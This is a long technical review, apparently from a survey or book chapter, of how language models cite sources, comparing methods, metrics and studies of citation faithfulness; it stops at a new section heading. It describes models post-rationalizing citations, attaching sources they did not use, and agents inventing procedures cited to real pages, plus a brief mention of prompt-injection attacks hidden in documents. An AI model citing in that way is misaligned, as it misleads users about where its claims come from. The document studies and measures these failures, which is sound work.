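1. **Prompting.** The model receives instructions, and nothing enforces them.
2. **Constrained decoding.** A program tracks whether the model is writing a claim, an identifier or a quotation, and permits only tokens that fit. If the output fails at any point, the model starts again from the beginning with more random word choices. After three failed retries, the system declines to answer.
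3. **Repair.** The model writes freely. If a quotation isn't exact, the program finds the most similar passage in the cited document and substitutes it. If that fails, the system also retries and may eventually decline.

The repair program measures similarity by dividing the number of distinct words the two texts share by the number that appear in either, and it accepts a score of 0.7 or more. In one example, the model wrote "responsive" where the document has "culturally responsible learning environments". The two sentences share 13 of 15 distinct words, a score of 0.87, so the program restored "responsible". Constrained decoding would have rejected "responsive" and restarted the whole answer.

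The researchers used ASQA, the biomedical set BioASQ, and ExpertQA, which covers 32 fields. BioASQ already had marked evidence passages. For the other two, GPT-5.4-mini marked the passages and the researchers reviewed them. The table shows how well the cited passages matched the marked ones, as F1 scores out of 100. It also includes two rival methods. One finds evidence after writing the answer, and the other, ReClaim, uses separately trained models for claims and evidence.

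| Method | ASQA | BioASQ | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompting | 12.8 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, constrained | 55.1 | 17.4 | 27.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, repair | 61.9 | 24.2 | 28.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B, prompting | 12.4 | 28.8 | 16.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B, constrained | 30.0 | 20.8 | 27.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B, repair | 41.8 | 20.9 | 30.1 |
| Answer first, then search | 75.1 | 16.8 | 32.7 |
| ReClaim with Qwen3-8B | 58.2 | 44.0 | 33.6 |

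Repair scored higher than constrained decoding in all six comparisons, though once by only 0.1 points. Refusals probably explain much of the gap on ASQA, where the constrained system declined 56.6% of the questions and the repair system 41.7%. Yeginbergen and colleagues suggest that some documents lacked explicit evidence, but they had already removed about 350 ASQA questions for that reason. On ExpertQA, the two systems had almost the same refusal rates (17.6% and 17.9%) and almost the same scores.

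Refusals were rare on BioASQ, at 5.0% and 3.5%, so they can't account for Qwen's seven-point gap there. Overlong quotations may be part of the reason, since they occurred in 22.2% of cases with constrained decoding and 14.2% with repair. Once a constrained model starts quoting, it can only continue with the document's words, even if it started in the wrong place. Zhang and colleagues found a similar weakness in rules that force a model to copy.

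Small citation units may also lower citation quality in themselves. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) compared units of different sizes in four models while keeping the total amount of cited text the same. Citation quality was 2% to 97% higher (median 40%) with the best-performing size than with the finest units, and the finest units hurt larger models more. The paper suggests that fine units stop a capable model from combining information across a wider context.

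Repair has its own weakness, because texts with nearly the same words can have opposite meanings. Suppose a document says, "The drug did not reduce the risk of stroke in older patients," and the model quotes it without "not". The sentences share 10 of 11 distinct words, so the program accepts the match and restores the missing word. The quotation is now exact, but it contradicts the claim before it. A reader who compares the two will notice the contradiction, which a program that only checks for exact quotation will miss.

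FullCite did not always beat its rivals. On ASQA, searching for evidence after writing the answer gave the best match, although quotations chosen that late cannot influence the answer. The same method was also best at identifying the right documents, with an F1 of 93.7, but ASQA had only 1.6 documents per question on average. On BioASQ, which had five documents per question, 81.8% of the citations produced by prompting were to the first two.

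Enforcing citations had mixed effects on the answers. On short factual questions in BioASQ, agreement with the reference answer rose from 42.2 with prompting to 52.6 with repair. On yes/no questions, F1 fell from 81.8 with prompting to 69.5 with repair and 63.9 with constrained decoding. Yeginbergen and colleagues discount the prompted model's higher score because it often omitted citations on these questions. Its answers were still more often right, so enforcing citations may reduce accuracy.

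### Choosing the evidence before writing

GopherCite and FullCite both place the quotation after the claim. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, reverse the order:

1. The model copies out relevant passages, and a program discards any that it can't find in the documents.
2. The model sorts the passages into groups, one for each sentence it will write.
3. The model writes each sentence from its group of passages and the sentences before it.

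In their notation, the model writes sentence sᵢ₊₁ according to P(sᵢ₊₁ | s₁, …, sᵢ, Cᵢ₊₁), where Cᵢ₊₁ is the group of passages. If the sentence depended on nothing else, the passages and the earlier sentences would form a bottleneck. In the prompted version, however, the model receives the documents with the chosen passages highlighted, so it can also read the surrounding text. That text is a side channel, as is the model's parametric memory.

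The version that people evaluated is even looser, because the model plans and writes in one response. It can see all the highlighted passages at once, and the link between a sentence and its passages depends on the plan the model wrote.

People compared this version with inline markers that cite whole documents, both using Google's Gemini Pro:

| Task and method | Sentences fully supported | Time to check |
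|---|---|---|
| Answering questions, markers | 87.6% | 59 seconds |
| Answering questions, evidence first | 94.4% | 35 seconds |
| Summarising documents, markers | 89.3% | 47 seconds |
| Summarising documents, evidence first | 79.9% | 22 seconds |

The shorter citations clearly saved time. On summaries, though, fewer sentences had full support, and the side channel seems to be one reason. Of 109 sentences without full support, about 42% had partial support, and the missing details often came from text next to the highlighted passage. Such details may be accurate, but the citation doesn't cover them.

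Giving the writing step only the highlighted passages would prevent this. But the model could still add facts from memory, or choose passages to fit an answer it had already reached, as a selector can when it classifies a review.

### How to score citations

To score an answer, evaluators usually split it into claims, often one per sentence, and decide which claims need a citation. For each claim, they use an *entailment model*, which judges whether one text implies another, or prompt a general language model to act as judge. Write φ(text, claim) = 1 if the text supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't. Gao and colleagues define two scores:

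- *Citation recall* is the share of claims for which φ(all the cited sources together, claim) = 1. A claim without a citation scores 0.
- *Citation precision* is the share of citations that contribute to a supported claim. A citation fails if its claim lacks support. It also fails if φ(this source, claim) = 0 while φ(the other cited sources, claim) = 1, since the claim doesn't need it.

Suppose an answer about a town library makes four claims with five citations:

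| Claim | Citations | What the sources say |
|---|---|---|
| The library opened in 1962 and has 80,000 books. | A, B | A gives the year and B the number of books. |
| It closes on Mondays. | C, D | C lists the opening hours. D is about parking. |
| Membership is free for everyone. | E | Membership is free for children. |
| A local architect designed the building. | none | – |

Sources A and B together support the first claim, and C supports the second. E supports only part of the third, and the fourth has no source. Recall is therefore 2/4, or 50%.

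Citations A and B both count towards precision because the first claim needs both for full support. C also counts, but D doesn't because C is sufficient without it. E doesn't count because its claim lacks full support. Precision is therefore 3/5, or 60%. Liu and colleagues combine the two scores with a harmonic mean, which gives 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 + 0.6), or about 55%.

Other definitions give very different results for the same answer. Under a judge prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a citation passes if it supports some key points of the claim, so E would pass and precision would rise to 80%. If an evaluator requires each source to support the whole claim on its own, A and B fail, and precision drops to 20%. Splitting the first claim into two, each with its own citation, would bring precision back to 60%. Citation scores from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

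The model used to judge citations can also make large errors. When Slobodkin and colleagues scored their question-answering systems with an entailment model, it rated 49.8% of sentences with inline markers as supported, while people rated 87.6% as supported. When the evidence was chosen first, the figures were 89.3% and 94.4%. Choosing evidence first therefore had an advantage of about 40 points in the automatic scores but only about 7 in the human ones. The inline markers cited more than 2,100 tokens of text per sentence on average, which was probably too much for the entailment model to handle well. Agreement among the human annotators was only fair on a sample of 101 sentences (a kappa of 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

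A poor answer can also get high citation scores. Gao and colleagues point out that a system could return the first search result and cite it, which would earn nearly perfect precision and recall. They therefore score fluency and correctness separately.

### Auditing deep research agents

*Deep research agents* are language-model systems that search the web over many steps and write long reports with citations. In August 2025, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues audited several of these agents and some ordinary AI search engines for *DeepTRACE*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference. They used 303 questions, 168 on debated issues and 135 from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

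For each answer, their program builds two grids with a row for each statement and a column for each source. The first marks which sources each statement cites, and the second marks which sources GPT-5 judges to support it. *Citation accuracy* is the share of citations that also appear in the second grid as supporting links. *Citation thoroughness* is the share of supporting links that the answer cites. If an answer has seven citations and ten supporting links, and four appear in both grids, its accuracy is 4/7 (57%) and its thoroughness is 4/10 (40%).

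| System | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| You.com deep research | 72.3% | 83.5% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 13.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 9.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 27.1% |
| You.com ARI | 39.3% | 96.8% |
| GPT-5 web search | 31.4% | 17.9% |

In the ordinary search engines, citation accuracy ranged from 39.8% for GPT-4.5 to 68.3% for You.com, with Perplexity at 49.0% and Bing at 65.8%. ARI averaged about 199 sources per answer, yet most of its citations failed the check, so listing more sources did not ensure better citations.

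These figures are rough. On 100 statements, the judge's verdicts correlated with those of human annotators at 0.62. The paper gives Gemini's accuracy as 50.3% in a table but 40.3% in the text.

The audit's most alarming results are the shares of relevant statements that no listed source supported: 97.5% for Perplexity deep research, 90.2% for Copilot and 12.5% for GPT-5 deep research. Some of these figures may be wrong. For GPT-5 deep research, GPT-5 web search and ARI, the share of statements that are relevant and the share of relevant statements without support add up to exactly 100%, but the two shares measure different things and there is no reason for them to add up to 100%.

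### Working links, relevant pages, unsupported facts

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, separated three questions about a citation. Does the link open? Is the page on the same topic as the claim? Does it support the specific facts? A program answered the first, and a judge model answered the other two. They ran 14 models in the same kind of research agent:

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Facts supported |
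|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
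| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

A reader who clicks on a few links and glances at the pages will therefore think the citations are better than they are. GPT-5.4 is the clearest case. Only one of its 2,159 link checks failed and nearly every page was relevant, but fewer than half of the citations passed the factual check.

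Some of those failures may come from the scoring. The program applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the preceding sentences that lack one, including sentences it may not belong to. It also checks each source separately, so two sources that support a sentence only in combination both fail. The sample may also be smaller than the 130 queries the paper describes. Its success rates for producing a cited report, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, are impossible with 130 queries but possible with 30.

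Onweller and colleagues then varied the maximum number of searches and other tool calls. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of citations with factual support fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92%. The researchers think the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many sources. That is plausible, but more searching may also lead a model to combine several sources in one sentence, which this scoring penalises. Scoring the sources together, as Gao and colleagues do, would help distinguish between the two explanations.

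### Finding where a citation went wrong

A research agent is often a team of language models. A *searcher* summarises web pages, a *researcher* turns the summaries into notes, and an *orchestrator* writes the final report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, tested each member of such teams against the text it had received. A judge model, GPT-5 mini, sorted the mistakes into four types:

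- *Hallucination:* the inputs don't fully support the sentence.
- *Uncited input reliance:* the inputs support it, but only with the help of text that had no citation.
- *Uncited output:* inputs with citations support it, but the sentence has none.
- *Insufficient citations:* the sentence has citations, but they don't cover everything it says.

They studied three open-source systems on 20 research tasks. AI-Q used GPT-5.2 as orchestrator and Nemotron Nano 30B as researcher. MS-Agent used GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano for different roles, and TrajectoryKit used the small model gpt-oss-20b throughout. Citation recall in the final reports was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

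These low figures have different causes. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the errors in final reports were hallucinations, often a precise statistic cited to a source that doesn't contain it. MS-Agent's orchestrator mostly made citation errors. It sometimes cited the identifiers of the team's internal notes, which mean nothing to a reader, so a claim could fail even when good evidence supported it.

MS-Agent's searcher, which summarised one page at a time, made mistakes in 0.9% of its summaries. AI-Q's search tool, which summarised several pages together, made mistakes in 62.0% of sentences, and its researcher did so in 70.8%. Different models did these jobs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of combining pages.

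Hirsch and colleagues traced each error in a final report to its origin by working backwards from the orchestrator. They attributed 84.7% of AI-Q's errors to the orchestrator, even though only 30.9% of its sentences contained a mistake. The method somewhat favours this result because it stops at the first mistake found, so when the researcher and the orchestrator both made mistakes over the same sentence, the error is attributed only to the orchestrator.

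Other errors passed through the team uncorrected. In one case, AI-Q's researcher invented a procedure for resizing a computing cluster on a schedule, including the commands, and cited a real documentation page that doesn't contain it. The orchestrator condensed this into a vaguer recommendation and kept the citation. Because the recommendation matched the researcher's notes, checking the orchestrator alone would have found no error.

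The study then tested two simple changes to AI-Q based on its findings, this time on 50 tasks. One replaced the researcher's notes with extracts from the pages they cited. The other was an instruction to the orchestrator: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations."

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| Extracts in place of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% |
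| Added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% |

Neither change much affected the overall quality of the reports. The gains in recall are about five points, but each figure has a standard error of three to four points, so the gains are promising and still uncertain. The improvement in precision from using extracts is clearer.

The automatic verdicts matched human labels for 76% of 50 sentences, so the exact shares of each type of error are uncertain too. But checking an agent's claims against its own inputs can reveal claims that did not come from its research, even when the cited page supports them. In one report, AI-Q's orchestrator cited a study of how much Japanese consumers would pay for safer food. Two parts of its sentence had no support in anything the orchestrator had received. The cited article does discuss some of those points, so a check against the article would have counted them as supported.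 Hirsch and colleagues suggest that the model was already familiar with the subject.

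## Testing whether a cited source was used

A page can support a statement even if the model didn't use the page to produce it. This is probably what happened when AI-Q's orchestrator cited a food-safety study for some points that appeared nowhere in its input. Wallat and colleagues call a citation *faithful* only if the cited document was in the model's input, supports the statement, and causally affected it. The usual citation scores, recall and precision, measure only whether the document supports the statement.

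In their Berlin example, document 1 names the capital. A citation of it is faithful if the model took the answer from the document and post-rationalized if the model answered from memory. A fuller version adds document 2, which only praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model answers from memory and cites document 2 because it contains the word "Berlin", the citation is both post-rationalized and wrong.

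An ordinary check catches only the citation of document 2. To find out whether the model used document 1, a tester has to change the input and run the model again. Wallat and colleagues derive two tests from their definition. In the first, the tester alters the relevant information in the cited document. The statement should then change, or the model should reach it from other evidence or from memory. In the second, the tester adds irrelevant documents. If the answer stays the same, the citation should too.

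### Planting words in another document

Wallat and colleagues used the test with irrelevant text on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations:

1. Command R+ answers a question from Natural Questions, a set of real user questions, using five Wikipedia passages.
2. The researchers take a short cited statement from the answer, usually two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", and append it to a different document.
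3. The model answers again, and the researchers check whether it now cites the doctored document for that statement.

When they planted the words in a random document, the model cited it in 12% of cases (116 of 936), compared with 57% for documents it had judged relevant but not cited and 55% for documents it had cited for something else. They interpret these citations as post-rationalization, because a bare "Emperor penguin" at the end of an unrelated passage isn't evidence.

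One weakness of the test is that editing the input can change the answer as well as the citation. The original statement reappeared in only 63% to 70% of the new answers. The researchers also didn't report how often the model would have cited each document if they had planted nothing in it.

### Subtracting a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added this comparison. They define the effect of planting as

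P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | no words planted).

They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and told it to end every sentence with exactly one citation. They took the longest four-word sequence, by character count, from each cited sentence and appended it to another passage.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon episode. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the article on Ledger was still in its input.

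The table shows results for four sets of questions. The first three use Wikipedia passages, and RAGTruth uses other web pages. Differences are in percentage points.

| Dataset | Passage not cited before | Difference | Passage cited for another sentence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52/371 − 0/371 | +14.0 | 58/69 − 69/69 | −15.9 |
| QAMPARI | 29/319 − 0/319 | +9.1 | 97/123 − 123/123 | −21.1 |
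| HAGRID | 64/433 − 0/433 | +14.8 | 50/61 − 61/61 | −18.0 |
| RAGTruth | 25/864 − 0/864 | +2.9 | 558/623 − 623/623 | −10.4 |

For passages the model hadn't cited before, the control is necessarily zero. Removing the planted words restores the original input exactly, and the model always chose the most probable next token, so it repeats its original answer, which didn't cite the passage for the sentence in question. The 14.0% on Natural Questions is therefore entirely an effect of planting.

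The results for passages cited elsewhere show that a rate without a control can mislead. On Natural Questions, the researchers chose 69 passages that the original answers already cited, so the citation rate without planting was 100%. With planting, the model cited the doctored passage somewhere in its answer in 58 of 69 cases, or 84%, a drop of 15.9 points. Without the control, that 84% would look like very strong evidence of post-rationalization.

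Planting did raise the rate for these passages, by 10.6 to 19.7 points, when Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the sentence the words came from. The negative result doesn't refute the 55% from Command R+, because Wallat and colleagues also looked for citations attached to the same statement.

When the passages were borrowed from unrelated questions, the effect was 2.1 to 10.8 points. The control made little difference here, because the models cited a borrowed passage that had no planted words in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

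Khan and Bhuyan summarise their main result as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions. That fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but the rate is one in eleven for QAMPARI and one in 35 for RAGTruth. They also give a pooled rate of 10.7%, which doesn't follow from their counts. Adding up the four datasets gives 170 of 1,987, or 8.6%, and averaging the four percentages gives 10.2%.

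All these rates are far below the 57% for Command R+. The models and prompts differed, and the way of counting probably mattered too. Command R+ could attach several citations to one statement, so it could cite the doctored document and still cite the original. Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence, so a citation to the doctored passage had to replace the original one. They also counted every answer, whereas the earlier study counted only those in which the statement reappeared.

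### Training for correct answers

Developers increasingly train search agents by reinforcement learning, rewarding them when the final answer matches a reference. Khan and Bhuyan tested whether this training also makes citations more faithful. They used three agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which other groups had trained from the same Qwen model.

It made no detectable difference for Search-R1 or ReSearch. Compared with the original model, the effect of planting changed by −1.2 to +4.3 points for Search-R1 and −1.6 to +0.8 points for ReSearch, and none of these changes was statistically significant. R-Search was slightly worse, with a larger effect on all four datasets, but only the 3.0-point increase on RAGTruth was significant.

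The study had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about seven percentage points, which is large given that none of the original rates was above 15%. On Natural Questions, training would have had to halve the rate to reach that threshold, so the study could have missed a smaller but useful improvement.

The test also differed from the agents' training, because Khan and Bhuyan switched off the agents' own searches and gave every model the same five passages. This made the comparison fair but may have affected the agents' behaviour. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions, compared with 30% for the original model. The result therefore doesn't show how faithfully these agents cite pages they find themselves. Still, the lack of improvement is unsurprising, because the agents get the same reward for a correct answer whichever passage they cite.

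### What a moved citation proves

In the Heath Ledger case, the model may well have taken the answer from the article on Ledger, then chosen a passage with similar wording to cite. The moved citation is good evidence that the model chooses citations partly by matching words, but is not by itself evidence that the answer came from memory.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more charitable interpretation, that a model citing the doctored passage may simply be following instructions. The prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and after planting, the cartoon passage does contain words from the answer. The researchers didn't check by hand how often this interpretation fits. They also always planted the words at the end of a passage, so the position may have contributed to the effect.

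A citation that doesn't change in a planting test is even weaker evidence that the model used the source. A model could remember that Berlin is the capital, read both documents carefully and cite the one that supports its answer. It would pass every planting test even though all its citations were post-rationalized.

### How one model decides to cite

Looking inside a model can show what makes it cite a source. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same question twice, once with a document that answered it and once with a document about something else. The question "What is the capital of Uganda?" came either with the sentence "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" or with a similar sentence about a different subject. They then copied internal activity from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to write an opening bracket,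 which starts a citation, or a full stop.

Transplanting the activity at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question is identical in both runs. Van Dort and Heuss think that the model marks the name as one that has already appeared in the document, and that later layers use this mark to determine whether to cite. The activity at the answer word, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences. We would expect it to matter more if the model cited because it had taken the answer from the document.

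The researchers could also control citations by strengthening or weakening the components they had found. Strengthening them by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on answer accuracy. Weakening a smaller set to 60% removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents. A model's tendency to cite can therefore change a lot while its answers stay nearly the same.

This is limited evidence that citing is partly separate from answering. It comes from one small model, mostly with one document at a time, and van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how the model produces the answer. They also say the model combines the earlier signals at the position of the answer word, so the answer has some relevance to the decision to cite.

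The irrelevant documents were about different subjects, so matching the name was enough to tell them apart from the relevant ones. A document that mentions Uganda but doesn't name its capital would better test whether the model checks more than the name.

### Citations that depend on presentation

Suppose two pages both state that a passport must be valid for six months. A model can correctly cite either, so its choice shows what affects citations besides whether a page supports the claim. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) studied 113 such pairs, which a GPT-5.4 search agent had found while answering everyday questions. They kept the rest of the conversation fixed, changed one thing about the documents and had the model write the final answer again.

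In one comparison, each sentence of a document was put on its own line as a list item, with the words and their order unchanged. This raised the chance that the answer cited the document by 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 12.4). On its own, this would suggest that layout can make a document more likely to be cited even when the evidence stays the same.

But the effect was inconsistent in the 30 groups of questions for which Selvam and Ghosh had generated answers twice. The list layout lowered the chance of a citation by 1.7 points in the original answers and by 8.3 points in the new ones. Selvam and Ghosh also added this comparison after their main analysis. The 6.7 points are therefore weak evidence for an effect of lists in general.

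Rewriting documents either as plain prose or with headings, lists and tables gave a more stable result. The structured version received 0.50 more citations per answer than the plain one, and the increase was about the same in newly generated answers. The total number of citations didn't rise, so the structured document gained a larger share of them. But the rewriting also changed some of the wording, so layout alone may not explain the increase.

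The study also shows why such tests need to change the input and not just compare documents. Documents originally ranked first in the search results were cited 85.1% of the time, while those ranked fifth were cited 42.8% of the time. But moving a document above its competitor raised its chance of being cited by only 7.9 percentage points, and did not raise it in 56 further pairs. Much of the original gap may be due to search engines putting better pages first.

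Just regenerating the answer changed whether the model cited a document in 15% of cases. A planting test with randomly sampled answers would have to subtract this variation, or it would count some of the variation as post-rationalization.

Selvam and Ghosh say that they measure visible credit, not which source the model relied on. A clearer layout might change which page the model takes its answer from, and the moved citation could then be faithful.

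### Removing the source

The most direct way to test whether a document affected the answer is to remove it. If the model took the capital of Germany from document 1, then removing document 1 should make "Berlin" less likely.

Another document that names the capital can hide the effect of removing the cited one, because the model can read the answer there instead. Memory can also hide it, because a model that remembers the capital can give the same answer with no documents. Suppose the probability of "Berlin" is 0.98 with two documents that state it, 0.97 with only one of them and 0.95 with neither. We would expect such small drops if the model had ignored the documents, but they are also compatible with the model having read the answer in document 1, since it could otherwise have got it from document 2 or from memory.

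A large drop is therefore good evidence that a document mattered, but a small drop is ambiguous. This is a serious limitation because redundant sources and well-known facts are common in ordinary searches.

### Altering the source

Editing the documents to contradict the model's memory avoids part of this problem, because the two then lead to different answers. If every document now gives Hamburg as the capital of Germany, a model that answers "Hamburg" followed the documents, and one that answers "Berlin" used its memory.

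In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether a model had used its sources by changing numbers in them, mostly dates. They chose a number that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages so that the model couldn't find the true value in another passage, and asked the question again.

When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, for example, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that Apple had released it on June 29, 1967. But the model answered 1037, the true date, when the passages dated the Seljuk Empire to 1866, and it cited two of the altered passages. The table shows how often each model kept the true value on questions from ASQA, and how many of those answers included a citation.

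| Model | Kept the true value | Of these, with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 6 of 498 (1.2%) | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 27 of 417 (6.5%) | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 38 of 456 (8.3%) | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 35 of 426 (8.2%) | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 56 of 420 (13.3%) | 50 of 56 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 70 of 446 (15.7%) | 66 of 70 |

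The models with 3 billion or more parameters attached citations to answers from memory about as readily as to answers from the passages. Larger Qwen models generally relied on memory more, but Llama did so more than a Qwen model nearly twice its size. The researchers didn't test frontier models, so we don't know whether the trend continues.

Small details of the method greatly affected these rates. At first, Abbas and colleagues edited the passages but not their titles, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" could still reveal the true year. When they also edited the titles and left out questions that contained the value, the rate for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 18.7% to 8.2%.

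The rate also rose with the size of the change. For the same model, it was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years from the truth, 8.2% at 18 to 40 years and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an absurd date is sensible. Abbas and colleagues accept that they are partly measuring resistance to contradicting evidence, and they consider the smallest change the closest to a test of where answers come from.

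The 14-billion-parameter model sometimes gave the planted answer along with a warning that it might be wrong. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the planted year, 2029, but added that the dates seemed too late and might be a mistake. Similar warnings appeared in 140 cases, about a quarter of its answers. The researchers count these as answers from the passages, and leaving them out would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

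A deeper problem is that the test alters the question the user asked. For 220 claims, the 7-billion-parameter model could produce the true value without any passages, but in 191 of these it followed the false passages when they contradicted its memory. In the original run, the documents and its memory agreed, so the test can't show which of them produced the answer. The rates in the table therefore don't estimate how many ordinary citations are unfaithful.

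### Whether a support check can find these cases

Abbas and colleagues also tried using an entailment model to detect answers that came from memory. It did no better than chance on any of the six models. They argue that such checks must fail because a model that answers from memory picks a source that agrees with its answer.

The argument is right about the Berlin example, but the experiment doesn't demonstrate it. The cited passages had been altered to contradict every answer from memory. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, none of the 35 answers from memory gave a value that appeared in the passage it cited. A reliable checker would have rejected all of them, yet the entailment model gave them slightly higher average support than the answers from the passages. The experiment therefore shows that the checker missed dates that didn't match the passages, which is a different problem from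 the one described in the argument.

A better signal was how much the passages changed the model's probabilities at the disputed number itself. Its AUC averaged 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. However, this signal largely reflects whether the model already knew the number. For claims that the 7-billion-parameter model could produce without passages, the AUC fell to 0.65. Even at the best setting, fewer than half of the answers the detector flagged came from memory.

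### Computing attribution by removing sentences

A developer can compute which parts of the input affected a statement instead of trusting the citations a model writes. Researchers call this *contributive* attribution, as opposed to *corroborative* attribution, which looks for sources that support the statement. If a model makes a false claim because it misread a sentence, contributive attribution should lead to that sentence, while a search for support may find nothing.

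Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this by removing many combinations of sentences:

1. Split the documents into sentences.
2. Remove a random selection of them, usually about half, and compute the probability p that the model would still write the same statement.
3. Repeat this 32 to 256 times.
4. Fit the formula ln(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + Σ wⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is 1 if sentence j was kept and 0 if it was removed.

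The weight wⱼ is the score for sentence j. The fitting method pushes most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

Removing sentences in random combinations helps when sources are redundant. Suppose either of two sentences is enough to raise the left-hand side of the formula from 0 to 4. The simpler method of removing one sentence at a time gives both a score of 0, because the other sentence is still there. In random combinations, the other sentence is missing half the time, and then the first one makes a difference of 4. Its average effect is 2, so an ordinary linear fit gives each sentence a weight of 2.

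If the model would write "Berlin" whichever sentences are kept, all the weights are close to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues intend this result to indicate that the answer came from training. But the weights are also close to zero when the model reads the fact in a document and could have answered from memory.

On two small models, removing the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest lowered the probability of the statement at least as much as removing those chosen by attention, gradients or similarity of meaning. In more than 95% of successful attacks that hid a malicious instruction in a document, ContextCite ranked that instruction as the most influential sentence. Such attacks are an easy case for a test that removes sentences, because neither another source nor the model's memory would produce the same response.

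Abbas and colleagues used ContextCite on a harder task, telling whether a model answered from memory or followed the passages. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, ContextCite's AUC was 0.507, almost exactly chance. Leaving out one passage at a time scored 0.541. They point out that neither method was designed for this purpose. Both measure how much a passage raises the probability of a claim, which is not the same as whether the claim came from that passage.

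Running the model so many times also takes a lot of compute. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes faster ways to approximate the effect of leaving out each source, including using a smaller model in place of the original model, though this makes the attributions less faithful to it.

### Tracing a word through the model

MIRAGE, the method in Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, uses the model's internal calculations to choose citations. It first compares the probabilities for each word of the answer with and without the documents, and keeps the words whose probabilities change most. For each of these, it finds the word the model would have preferred without the documents. It then uses gradients to find which document words most affected the choice between that word and the one in the answer, and cites the documents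 that contain them.

For example, a model might write "smaller" after reading the documents but "PC" without them. If the word "few" in document 1 has the largest gradient for this choice, MIRAGE cites document 1. This requires access to the model's weights, so it doesn't work on closed models.

On short answers in five languages, MIRAGE matched people's judgements about which documents supported an answer 83.4% of the time without tuning, and 86.7% after tuning on 142 examples. An entailment model using machine translation reached 84.2%. On longer answers, MIRAGE's citations for the model Zephyr scored an F1 of 45.6 in an automatic evaluation, compared with 30.6 for Zephyr's own citations. For LLaMA 2, the scores were much closer, at 27.6 and 26.0.

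These scores measure support, so they don't establish that MIRAGE identifies the documents a model used. Qi and colleagues give an example that favours MIRAGE. A user asked how a library book's bar code sets off an alarm, and the model answered that entering a code on a keypad prevents false alarms. Both the model and the entailment checker cited a document about home security, which describes using a code to stop a siren after it has gone off. MIRAGE cited nothing. That was the better decision because the document doesn't support the answer, but the researchers didn't alter the document to see whether it had influenced the answer.

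MIRAGE has the same difficulty with memory as the methods that remove text. If "Berlin" is nearly certain with or without the documents, MIRAGE won't select the word, even if the model read it in document 1. MIRAGE also uses gradients, which describe only the effect of very small changes to the input.

### Training a model to cite what it used

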